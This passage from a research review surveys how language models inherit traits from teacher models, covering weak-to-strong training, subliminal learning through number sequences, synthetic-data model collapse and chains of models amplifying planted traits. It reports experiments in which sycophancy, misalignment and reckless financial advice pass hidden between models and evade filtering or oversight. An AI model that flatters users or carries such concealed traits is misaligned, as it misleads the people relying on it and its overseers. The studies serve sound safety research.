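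A student can also outperform its teacher on familiar data and lose that advantage on other data. Le and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 or 1.7 billion, then tested them on preference data from other sources. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another dataset about harmlessness. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% did worse than its teacher on one of the other datasets. Le and colleagues suspect that training on the teacher's labels moves a student away from useful features it learned in pretraining. Penalizing that drift gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. These results confirm the weakness that Burns and colleagues found in reward modeling, but they do not show how it changes with student size because each model family had only one size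 of student.

### Errors that models already share

Sharing an error with a teacher does not prove that a student inherited it, because the student might have made the same error anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are after allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

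Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. If that is 60% and the real models agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment, including the confidence loss, on 15 of the language tasks. They used open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters as teachers and 7 to 9 billion as students. On average, the teachers were right 79.2% of the time, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which corresponds to a PGR of about 46%. The result therefore holds outside OpenAI's models. Gains were larger on tasks where teacher and student had been less similar before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. This correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers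 controlled for differences in accuracy, so those differences accounted for much of it.

Comparing a student with its ceiling model, a copy of the same model trained on correct labels, separates inherited errors from errors the student would have made anyway. When the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the teacher's error the other 28%. The students also learned something useful from their teachers, since they were right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

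In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models also made more similar errors on two leaderboards, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

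This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students agree less with their teacher's errors, but the two studies made different comparisons. Burns and colleagues kept the teacher fixed while the student grew, so the gap in ability widened. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A company that trains a new chatbot on its previous one's log may be closer to the second situation, in which the new model is more likely to agree with the old one's errors.

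### From wrong answers to influence patterns

The evidence that larger students resist a teacher's errors comes mainly from questions with correct answers. A large model's knowledge of science can help it resist a wrong label that conflicts with that knowledge, but excessive praise for a user's poem may not contradict anything the model has learned. If the praise also depends on something easy to detect, such as the user having written the poem, it belongs with the easily imitated errors, which students were worst at resisting. Reward modeling is the task closest to influence patterns, because its labels concern what people prefer, and on that task students recovered little of the gap. But Burns and colleagues did not report whether the copied errors favored flattery or any other habit.

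Counting copied errors also cannot reveal amplification, because the teacher's error rate on the questions it got wrong is 100% by definition, and the student can only match or reduce it. A student trained by a flattering teacher could also flatter in new situations, so a test would need to measure the student's overall rate of flattery. Removing flattering answers from the log might not prevent inheritance, since students can acquire some traits from apparently unrelated data.

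Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic because their students had not been pretrained to imitate weaker models, whereas future models would probably be very good at predicting what their human supervisors would say. This difference is now smaller when the teacher is a language model. AI-written text is now common on the web, so a new model's pretraining data is likely to include examples of earlier chatbots' habits. The model may then need only a few labels from an old chatbot to start imitating that chatbot.

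## Traits passed from teacher to student through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student language model can pick up a teacher model's preference for an animal by training on lists of random numbers the teacher generated. They called this subliminal learning. It works best when the student starts as a copy of the teacher, which is impossible when the student is larger.

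### A preference carried by numbers

In the basic experiment, the teacher is a chatbot instructed to love, say, owls. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any output that refers to owls or breaks the format. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as the same chatbot without the instruction, on the remaining lists. A control student gets the same training on numbers from a chatbot without the instruction. Both students then answer questions about their favorite animal.

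Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with open models and extended it to other preferences, including for politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher favored Trump named him in about 78%. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's did little better than chance, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

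The effect was also inconsistent. Ministral 8B, another open model, showed almost none of it. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. A student can also acquire a preference that is close to the teacher's but not identical. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that in 75.3% of 900 tests, the probability of some other answer rose more, relative to its starting value, than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

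The log contains no answers about animals, so amplification is best measured against the teacher's own rate. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B named the assigned animal 98% of the time when given the teacher's instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), students of the same model named cats 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0% before training. The students therefore acquired a strong preference, but probably a weaker one than the teacher's.

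### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about a single small training step. In simplified form, suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The teacher's output on any input *x* then changes by about *J*Δ_T, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one step toward matching that output, its own weights change by

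Δ_S = η × *J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T,

where η is the learning rate, which is positive. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η × ‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if *x* has nothing to do with owls.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The model's liking for owls is *u*, and its tendency to write a certain number is *u* + *v*. Training on owls raises the teacher's *u* to 1, which also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. A student trained only to match that tendency raises *u* and *v* equally, to 0.5 each, and so acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls.

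Now suppose another model's number score is *v* − *u*. Matching the teacher's score of 1 moves *v* to 0.5 and *u* to −0.5, so this student's preference for owls falls. In a real network, the links between numbers and owls depend on the weights, so separately trained networks will have different links. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues similarly that teacher and student must share the structures that turn a bias into a shift in outputs.

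The argument applies only to the first training step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked the later steps in small networks that learn to recognize handwritten digits. The student trained only on the teacher's extra outputs, which don't represent any digit, yet it learned to recognize digits. The student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the teacher's trait throughout training, and this alignment helped cause the transfer.

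### Distilling a steering vector

Blank and colleagues offer a more specific account for language models, based on steering vectors. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behavior in some direction. To find the teacher's vector, they averaged the difference between its activations with the cat-loving instruction and with a neutral one. They found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's, while a student trained on neutral numbers showed little alignment.

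They then tested whether the vector causes the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher was writing numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model with no instruction, its numbers passed on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half the effect. The account also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either.

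According to Blank and colleagues, a steering vector affects a model's output in two ways. It produces meaningful effects, such as mentions of cats, which filtering removes. It also produces arbitrary effects that depend on the model's internals, such as a slight change in which numbers the model picks. A student with the same internals can reproduce the arbitrary effects by learning the same vector, and it then acquires the preference for cats too. Training on those effects doesn't push a student with different internals toward that vector in the same way.

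Tests between unrelated models fit this account. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from another developer, and trained OLMo-3-7B on numbers from Qwen2.5-7B. Each teacher had a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. The student's preference for its teacher's animal fell in four of the six cases and rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in the other two.

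The account does not explain everything that can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's letter-counting accuracy reached 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a more capable teacher, while the best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. Blank and colleagues also found that their explanation did not work for the digit-recognition networks.

### Weak transfer between separately trained models

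Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of a teacher and student's shared history matter. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in initial weights and in the order of pretraining data. Over thousands of runs, they gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers and compared each student with controls. The table below shows the results for dogs. Models have 160 million parameters unless the table gives another size.

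| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 96% | 49.0 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 54% | 10.4 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 28% | 3.3 points |
| Both different | 14% | 5.6 points |
| Both different, student has 410 million parameters | 20% | 1.4 points |
| Both different, teacher has 410 million parameters | 11% | 4.0 points |

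Each of these shares is higher than chance would explain, so shared initial weights are not necessary. They help in Pythia, although much of the advantage disappears if the models see their pretraining data in different orders. In the OLMo family, models that shared only their initial weights had no detectable advantage over unrelated ones.

Tang and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict the failed transfers between OLMo and Qwen. They searched many training settings for unusually strong results, and most runs between unrelated models stayed within the range of the controls. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text.

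A teacher's behavior also predicts what a student will inherit less well when the student is a different model. Tang and colleagues gave 102 copies of one Pythia model a preference for dogs, in varying strengths, and ranked them by how much of the preference their students acquired. The strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variance in these ranks when the student was the same model, but between 12.2% and 43.8% when the students were six closely related models. All six shared the teacher's initial weights and differed only in data order or training details, so these figures do not describe unrelated models.

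Models also become more receptive to hidden traits during pretraining. A student taken from late in pretraining generally acquired more from the same teacher than one taken from early in pretraining. The ability to pass on a preference developed on a separate schedule, so some versions of a model were better teachers than students.

### What happens when the student is larger

Blank and colleagues varied student size by training five sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers from the same teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model with a preference for cats.

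| Student's parameters | Named cats before training | Named cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 billion (same model as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The preference passed only to the student that started as the same model as the teacher, not to smaller or larger students. This experiment does not isolate the effect of size, because networks of different sizes cannot start with identical weights. The 14-billion-parameter student might have failed to acquire the preference because it was larger or because it was a different network, and the smaller students' results suggest that using a different network was enough to prevent the transfer.

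Some of the Pythia results allow a fairer comparison between two sizes of student, both unrelated to the teacher. With a 160-million-parameter teacher, the larger students exceeded every control more often than the smaller ones (20% against 14%), but their median gain was lower. Tang and colleagues did not test this difference, and the two groups used different sets of training settings, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

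Size mattered more when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this method, the student writes ordinary text, and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues tested whether a preference for bears would pass between Pythia models of five sizes, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, when they were trained on one another this way. The smallest teacher passed its preference to every larger student about as well as to a copy of itself. The smallest student acquired almost nothing from teachers with a billion parameters or more, although larger students did learn from them. Greater capacity therefore increased inheritance between the smallest student and the rest, but the experiment had only one pretrained model of each size, so the smallest may be unreceptive for reasons other than its size.

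Much of this transfer also came through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. The training text contained no bears, but the teacher often gave the word "bear" a raised probability as the next token. Tang and colleagues tested a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed animal names from the comparison, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter teacher to the 410-million-parameter student. A log of finished text does not contain these probabilities, so this kind of transfer would not occur when a company trains on old transcripts, but it might if the company distills its old model directly.

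Researchers can keep the same starting weights and vary how much of the student they train. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. A setting called the rank determines how complex a change the new weights can make. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that tuning the learning rate separately for each rank removed this pattern. Transfer of the preference was then strongest at the lowest ranks, and extra capacity weakened it.

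*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* explains this by treating a hidden preference as a simple change to the student. A student that can make only simple changes is therefore more likely to fit the teacher's numbers by adopting the preference, while one with more freedom can fit them in other ways. Greater capacity reduces transfer here, but the capacity being varied is LoRA rank, which limits what a student can learn during fine-tuning, rather than the size of the whole model. Transfer does not require LoRA, since Tang and colleagues also found some when they trained all of a student's weights.

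No experiment has yet isolated the effect of student size on subliminal learning. An experiment could do so by enlarging a single trained network into several sizes that initially give the same outputs, then training each on numbers generated by the same teacher.

### When the data carries meaning

A larger successor will usually have new initial weights and a new pretraining run, so the evidence from number sequences suggests that it would inherit little through unrelated data. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a new version from the same pretrained model that produced the log. But if flattering replies remain in the log, any student that can read them can imitate them, whatever its initial weights.

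Filtered text lies between these extremes. Hu and colleagues note that Draganov and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Answers to such a range of prompts can express an attitude in many small ways without stating it, and some of these expressions may have the same meaning across models.

A model can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. Hu and colleagues used an existing method to select examples from a public set of human and AI preferences by how well they agree with an instruction. Training on the selected examples made students sycophantic or otherwise misaligned, and the effect held across different student models. A company that uses an old chatbot to choose which logged conversations to keep could therefore pass on the chatbot's sycophancy to a successor with entirely different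 weights. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student acquired a hidden trait only through the scores that another model gave to the student's own outputs.

Hu and colleagues also developed a method to look for such traits before training. It searches for an instruction that would make the data more predictable, then has the model put that instruction into words. On number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. The method also recovered descriptions of the traits in the selected preference data, including when the student was a different model.

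## Larger models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data

The students in the last section trained only on a teacher's outputs, but developers usually pretrain large language models on a mixture of text by people and text from earlier models. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger models are harmed more by the synthetic text. They found that extra capacity worsens the damage up to the interpolation threshold and reduces it beyond that point.

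### Two meanings of model collapse

Model collapse first meant a gradual loss of quality over several rounds of training, with each new model trained on the previous model's outputs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses the term this way. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) connected model collapse to scaling laws, which describe how a model's error declines regularly as developers add data and parameters. If synthetic data slows or stops that decline, extra data becomes less useful.

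*Strong Model Collapse* uses the second meaning. It mostly studies a single round of training and counts it as collapse if a fixed share of synthetic data keeps the error above some level, even a very low one, however large the dataset becomes. *Position* (2025), a paper about the competing meanings of the term, contrasts this definition with a stricter one, under which a model collapses only if its error keeps growing from round to round. The same model can count as collapsed under one definition but not the other.

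### The error that more data cannot remove

Dohmatob and colleagues began with linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The real examples follow the correct weights. The synthetic examples follow slightly different ones, as if an imperfect earlier model had labeled them. Training treats both kinds alike, and the test uses only the real source. If the inputs are uncorrelated and there are fewer inputs than examples, the average squared error is approximately

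error = σ² × φ/(1 − φ) + [*p*₂² + *p*₁*p*₂ × φ/(1 − φ)] × *c*²

Here φ (phi) is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. The label noise has variance σ². The real and synthetic shares of the data are *p*₁ and *p*₂, which sum to 1. Finally, *c*² is the average squared difference between the predictions of the correct weights and those of the synthetic weights, so good synthetic data has a small *c*².

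The first part of the formula is the ordinary error from learning with a limited number of noisy examples, and the second is the extra error from the synthetic data. Suppose there are ten examples for every input (φ = 0.1), 10% of the examples are synthetic, and σ and *c* are both 1. The first part is then 0.111, and the second is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.111, or 0.02, for a total of 0.131. With unlimited data, φ is zero and the first part vanishes, but the second part is still 0.01.

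That remainder is *p*₂²*c*². Given unlimited data, regression learns the average of the two sets of weights, in proportion to their shares of the data, so the learned weights lie 10% of the way from the correct ones to the synthetic ones. Squaring 10% gives 0.01.

Whether a developer should discard the synthetic examples depends on how many real ones would be left. Suppose the synthetic data is better, with *c*² = 0.1, and still makes up 10% of the total:

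| Examples per input | Error with all the data | Error with only the real 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |

The synthetic data helps when examples are scarce because it reduces the effect of noise. With a hundred times as much data, noise matters little, and the wrong weights hurt more than the extra examples help.

Dohmatob and colleagues stress that one synthetic example per thousand can be enough for collapse. In this formula, however, that share leaves a remainder of only one millionth of *c*². If σ and *c* are both 1, a model would need about a million examples per input before its ordinary error fell that low. "Strong" collapse therefore means that the damage persists, but it may be too slight to notice when the synthetic share is small.

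They also tested two remedies. Giving the synthetic examples less weight did not solve the problem, because with plenty of data the best weight for poor synthetic examples approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. Relabeling the synthetic examples with the newest model and retraining several times restored the normal rate of improvement, but the result was still worse than training on the real examples alone.

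### How model size enters the theory

Ordinary linear regression has one weight per input, so its size cannot vary separately from the data. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore added a random projection, which turns the *d* inputs into *m* random combinations, and trained only the *m* weights on those combinations. The result resembles a neural network with *m* neurons whose first layer stays fixed. The width *m* measures the model's capacity.

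With unlimited data, a wider model reproduces both sources more completely. Suppose there are 600 uncorrelated inputs, 10% of the data is synthetic, *c* is 1, and the correct answers have a mean square of 1. A model of width 300 can express about half of any rule. It misses half of the correct rule, which adds 0.5 to its error, and inherits half of the error from the synthetic data, which adds another 0.005. A model of width 600 can express both rules in full, so its only error is the 0.01 from the synthetic data.

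Synthetic data causes twice as much error in the wider model, but that model is still about 50 times more accurate overall. A larger model can therefore "suffer more" from synthetic data and still perform better.

With limited data, the interpolation threshold also matters. This is the point *m* = *n*, where the model has as many weights as training examples. Only one set of weights then fits every example exactly, including the noise and the contradictions between real and synthetic examples. Such a fit can require very large positive and negative weights, which make predictions on new cases very inaccurate. Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data, and a slight penalty on large weights makes training choose one with small weights, so predictions become more stable.

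Dohmatob and colleagues proved that synthetic data adds a third part to the two that make up the total error with purely real data. Without a penalty on large weights, all three parts become infinite at the threshold. In a simulation with 600 inputs, 300 real examples and 200 synthetic ones, the extra part rose with width, peaked at a width of 500, and then fell without reaching zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of the subject, also places the harmful effect of size below the threshold.

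The best model width depended on the quality of the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues kept 600 inputs and 500 examples but made 50, 200 or 400 of the examples synthetic. When the synthetic weights were close to the correct ones, the largest models generally did best. When the weights were far off, a medium-sized model did best because it could learn much of the correct rule without approaching the unstable region. Very small models were never best because they did badly even on real data.

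### Tests on handwritten digits and children's stories

The theory covers models whose first layer is fixed, so Dohmatob and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and replaced the correct labels with noisy ones from another network. The new networks had two layers, with 100 to 10,000 hidden neurons. With 10,000 to 50,000 training images, the wider networks generally made larger errors on correctly labeled test images.

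A broader version of the test varied the labeling network's accuracy from 97.9% to 74.6%. With the best labels, the new networks came close to the best possible accuracy. As the labels got worse, error began to rise and then fall as width increased, as in the theory. With only 2,000 images, most of the networks were wider than the width at which error peaked, so greater width reduced error. With 40,000 images, both the rise and the fall were visible.

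The language model test used BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple stories. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on the stories, then used it to generate a synthetic set ten times as large. They trained new models with 12, 18 and 24 layers on the synthetic stories alone and measured how well each predicted stories like the originals. The deeper models had lower loss when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but higher loss than the shallower models above about 30 billion.

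This fits the theory if more tokens move a model of fixed size from above the threshold to below it, where extra capacity does harm. The match is loose, though, because the largest model had 204 million parameters. Even at 10 billion tokens, it had about 50 tokens per parameter, so a simple count would put it well below the threshold throughout.

Ordinary overfitting might also explain part of the reversal. Judging by the length of the stories, the synthetic set probably contained between 4 and 11 billion tokens, so training on 30 billion tokens would have repeated it several times. Larger models tend to memorize repeated text sooner. Training models of the same three sizes for just as long on the original stories would show how much of the reversal comes from synthetic data, but Dohmatob and colleagues report no such comparison.

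The "real" stories in this test also came from a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. This does not undermine the comparison, because "real" data in this theory means only data from the source that the developer wants the model to match.

### Copying the wrong source is not amplification

All these experiments measure the error between a model's predictions and the real source. This error increases when a model faithfully copies the synthetic source, so an increase with model size is not evidence that larger models exaggerate what they copy. In the regression with unlimited data, the model matches the average of its training data, so its amplification relative to the log is zero.

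Squared error also doesn't show the direction of a change. A model that flattered less than either source would have a higher error, as would one that flattered more. Near the threshold, much of the error comes from predictions that vary widely in both directions from one training sample to the next, whereas a habit shifts them consistently in one direction. Dohmatob and colleagues did not measure how often their models showed a habit such as flattery.

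### Large studies of synthetic pretraining data

The theory predicts that a fixed share of imperfect synthetic data eventually does more harm than good. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 1,000 language models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters. The training data mixed ordinary web text with three kinds of synthetic text, all written by a 7-billion-parameter model. The first kind was web pages rewritten in clear prose, and the second was web pages rewritten as questions and answers. The third was new textbook chapters that took only their topics from the web.

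Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But when the dataset was large, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Textbook chapters were much less useful. Alone, they gave notably higher loss than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

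Kang and colleagues then searched for the best share of each kind, using models with up to 1 billion parameters:

| Synthetic text | Best share, smaller models and datasets | Best share, larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | About 30% | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | About 50% | About 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Often under 5% | Higher, but usually below the shares for rewritten text |

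Kang and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model size. The estimated loss was lower for every mixture that included synthetic text than for web text alone. This contradicts the prediction that any lasting share of synthetic data leaves a model worse off, although the estimates extend far beyond the models they trained.

The results may disagree partly because the tests differed. Dohmatob and colleagues tested models on the same source as their real data, so any departure from that source counted as an error. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages but tested on a range of other English texts, including Wikipedia articles. Rewriting a messy page in clear prose could bring it closer to such texts, but the benefit must come from something other than vocabulary, because the unfiltered pages had the closest word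 frequencies to the test texts.

The two studies partly agree on model size. Kang and colleagues held the data at 50 billion tokens and varied only the model, which makes this the closest large-scale comparison to the capacity effect in the theory. High shares of synthetic data worked less well in larger models. As model size increased, a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text became slightly worse than one with a third, and the benefit of adding textbooks seemed to shrink, though the differences were small.

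Synthetic data can still help when the model is tested on text from the original source. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. When they added up to 32 rewritten versions of each document to the training mixture, the model's loss on new web text from the same source fell from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that matching this without synthetic data would take 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised that figure to 1.64. The gains were larger for a model five times the size.

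This does not refute the theory. The smaller model already had more parameters than there were tokens of real text. By a simple count, that puts it beyond the threshold, where extra size should help. Real data was also scarce, as in the first row of the regression example. Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote the documents, was trained on far more text than the student, so its versions probably contained useful outside knowledge.

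*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models and counted the compute used for rewriting as part of the training budget. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote educational web pages as tables, tutorials and similar formats. On general text, the best share of rewritten data rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest, which trained a 22-billion-parameter model. An earlier projection had suggested that paraphrased data would stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters.

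| Bits per byte (lower is better) | Natural text only | 32% rewritten | The rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Programming code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The larger model predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than the smaller model that had rewritten its training data, so the smaller model's ability did not limit the larger one's. On code, training on the rewritten text closed about 69% of the gap between a model trained only on natural text and the rewriting model. The educational pages contained relatively little good code, so much of the larger model's ability to predict code probably came from the smaller one.

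The rise in the best share can't be attributed to capacity alone, because the larger runs also used more data and rewriting took less compute relative to the rest of training. This may be why the best share rose with scale for Roberts and colleagues, while Kang and colleagues found that larger models handled high shares less well.

A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues removed most of the outside knowledge. For each of four model sizes up to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on 5 billion tokens of web text. They taught it the format with only 1,000 examples of another model's rewriting. At every size, new models trained on both the original and rewritten text had lower loss than models trained repeatedly on the original alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as training got longer. Without rewritten text, long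 training led to overfitting, so much of the benefit may come from replacing exact repetition with variation.

Larger models can have a similar advantage in fine-tuning. *Optimsyn* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters improved on most tests up to 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples, then leveled off or got slightly worse. A model with 14 billion parameters kept improving on several tests up to 40,000 examples, the largest number tried.

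Each rewritten text is based on something a person wrote, which may be why rewriting did better than generating textbook chapters from a topic alone. Chat logs fall between the two, since a person wrote the question but the old chatbot wrote the answer. These studies judge a model mainly by how well it predicts text, but a model could predict human writing better than its predecessor and still adopt its predecessor's tone in its own answers.

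### Keeping the original data

When training is repeated over several rounds, the error depends on whether earlier data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the dataset in each round with the newest model's outputs to adding those outputs to all earlier data, including the original human data. The error grows without limit when the data is replaced but levels off when it accumulates. *Position* points out that the share of real data in an accumulating dataset still falls toward zero, so avoiding this kind of collapse does not require keeping that share constant.

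*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains that in linear regression, when synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it, the excess error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times that of the first model, which trained only on real data.

The number comes from adding up the squared error from each round. In round *k*, the dataset contains *k* batches of equal size, so random error in the newest batch shifts the model only 1/*k* as much as it would if the model trained on that batch alone. Round *k* therefore adds 1/*k*² of the first round's squared error, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. If each new batch replaces the earlier data instead, every round adds as much squared error as the first.

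This limit assumes that each batch's error is random. Influence patterns are systematic, so suppose every model makes its outputs more flattering than its training would imply, by the same small amount. With accumulation, round *k* then adds 1/*k* of that amount, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound.

| | Replacing data | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| Random squared error after 10 rounds (first round = 1) | 10 | 1.55 |
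| Random squared error after 100 rounds | 100 | 1.63 |
| Systematic shift after 10 rounds (one model's push = 1) | 9 | 1.93 |
| Systematic shift after 100 rounds | 99 | 4.19 |

Accumulating data therefore stops random error from growing but only slows the drift caused by a consistent bias. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* studies how quickly the sample must grow from round to round to prevent collapse, but a larger sample also averages out only random error.

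Adding new human data in every round can limit a systematic shift too, as it did for the image taggers with a stability bound. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyzes this arrangement for several kinds of statistical model and derives both the best weight for the new data and the weight above which collapse does not occur. However, developers can give real data more weight only if they know which data is real.

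## Traits passed through successive language models

The calculation at the end of the last section assumed that every model makes its outputs slightly more flattering than its training data. Roe and colleagues tested whether language models drift this way by training chains of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. When each model only imitated the one before, traits usually faded or held steady. They grew reliably only when one model kept training to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The experiments covered models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters but didn't isolate the effect of size.

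### Seven planted traits

Each chain began with one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment, which here included reckless financial advice. To plant the trait, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples written by a language model. This seed model produced training data for the next model, which produced data for the one after. Each round of training is called a cycle.

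GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later. A chain that gains 4 points per cycle therefore qualifies in cycle four, even though no model in it exceeds its own training data by more than 4 points.

| Training method | Models | Result |
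|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat answers | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly decay or no change |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen3 8B and 32B | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO, weights carried over | Qwen3 4B | Amplification across a wide range of settings |
| DPO, restarted each cycle | Qwen3 4B | Almost no amplification |

The synthetic documents imitate model-written text on the web. The model received a neutral opening, such as a line about a teenager winning a science competition, and continued it freely. For both documents and chat answers, each cycle normally started from a fresh copy of the initial model, so the trait could pass to the next cycle only through the text.

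### Rare growth under imitation

Of the 12 amplifying runs with synthetic documents (4.4% of the total), five amplified bliss, five pessimism about Nvidia and two misalignment. Small changes in the amount of data could determine whether a trait grew. In Qwen3 32B, misalignment grew when each cycle passed on 30 documents, but held steady or decayed with 50.

SFT was just as sensitive. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each cycle passed on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets preserved traits better without strengthening them. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles.

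Roe and colleagues then repeated the SFT runs that had amplified a trait, changing only the random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, including 5 of 40 for sycophancy. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did, partly because the retrained seed model often lacked the trait. Small changes in training could greatly change how strongly a seed model showed a trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 seed examples to 16 raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it past 80.

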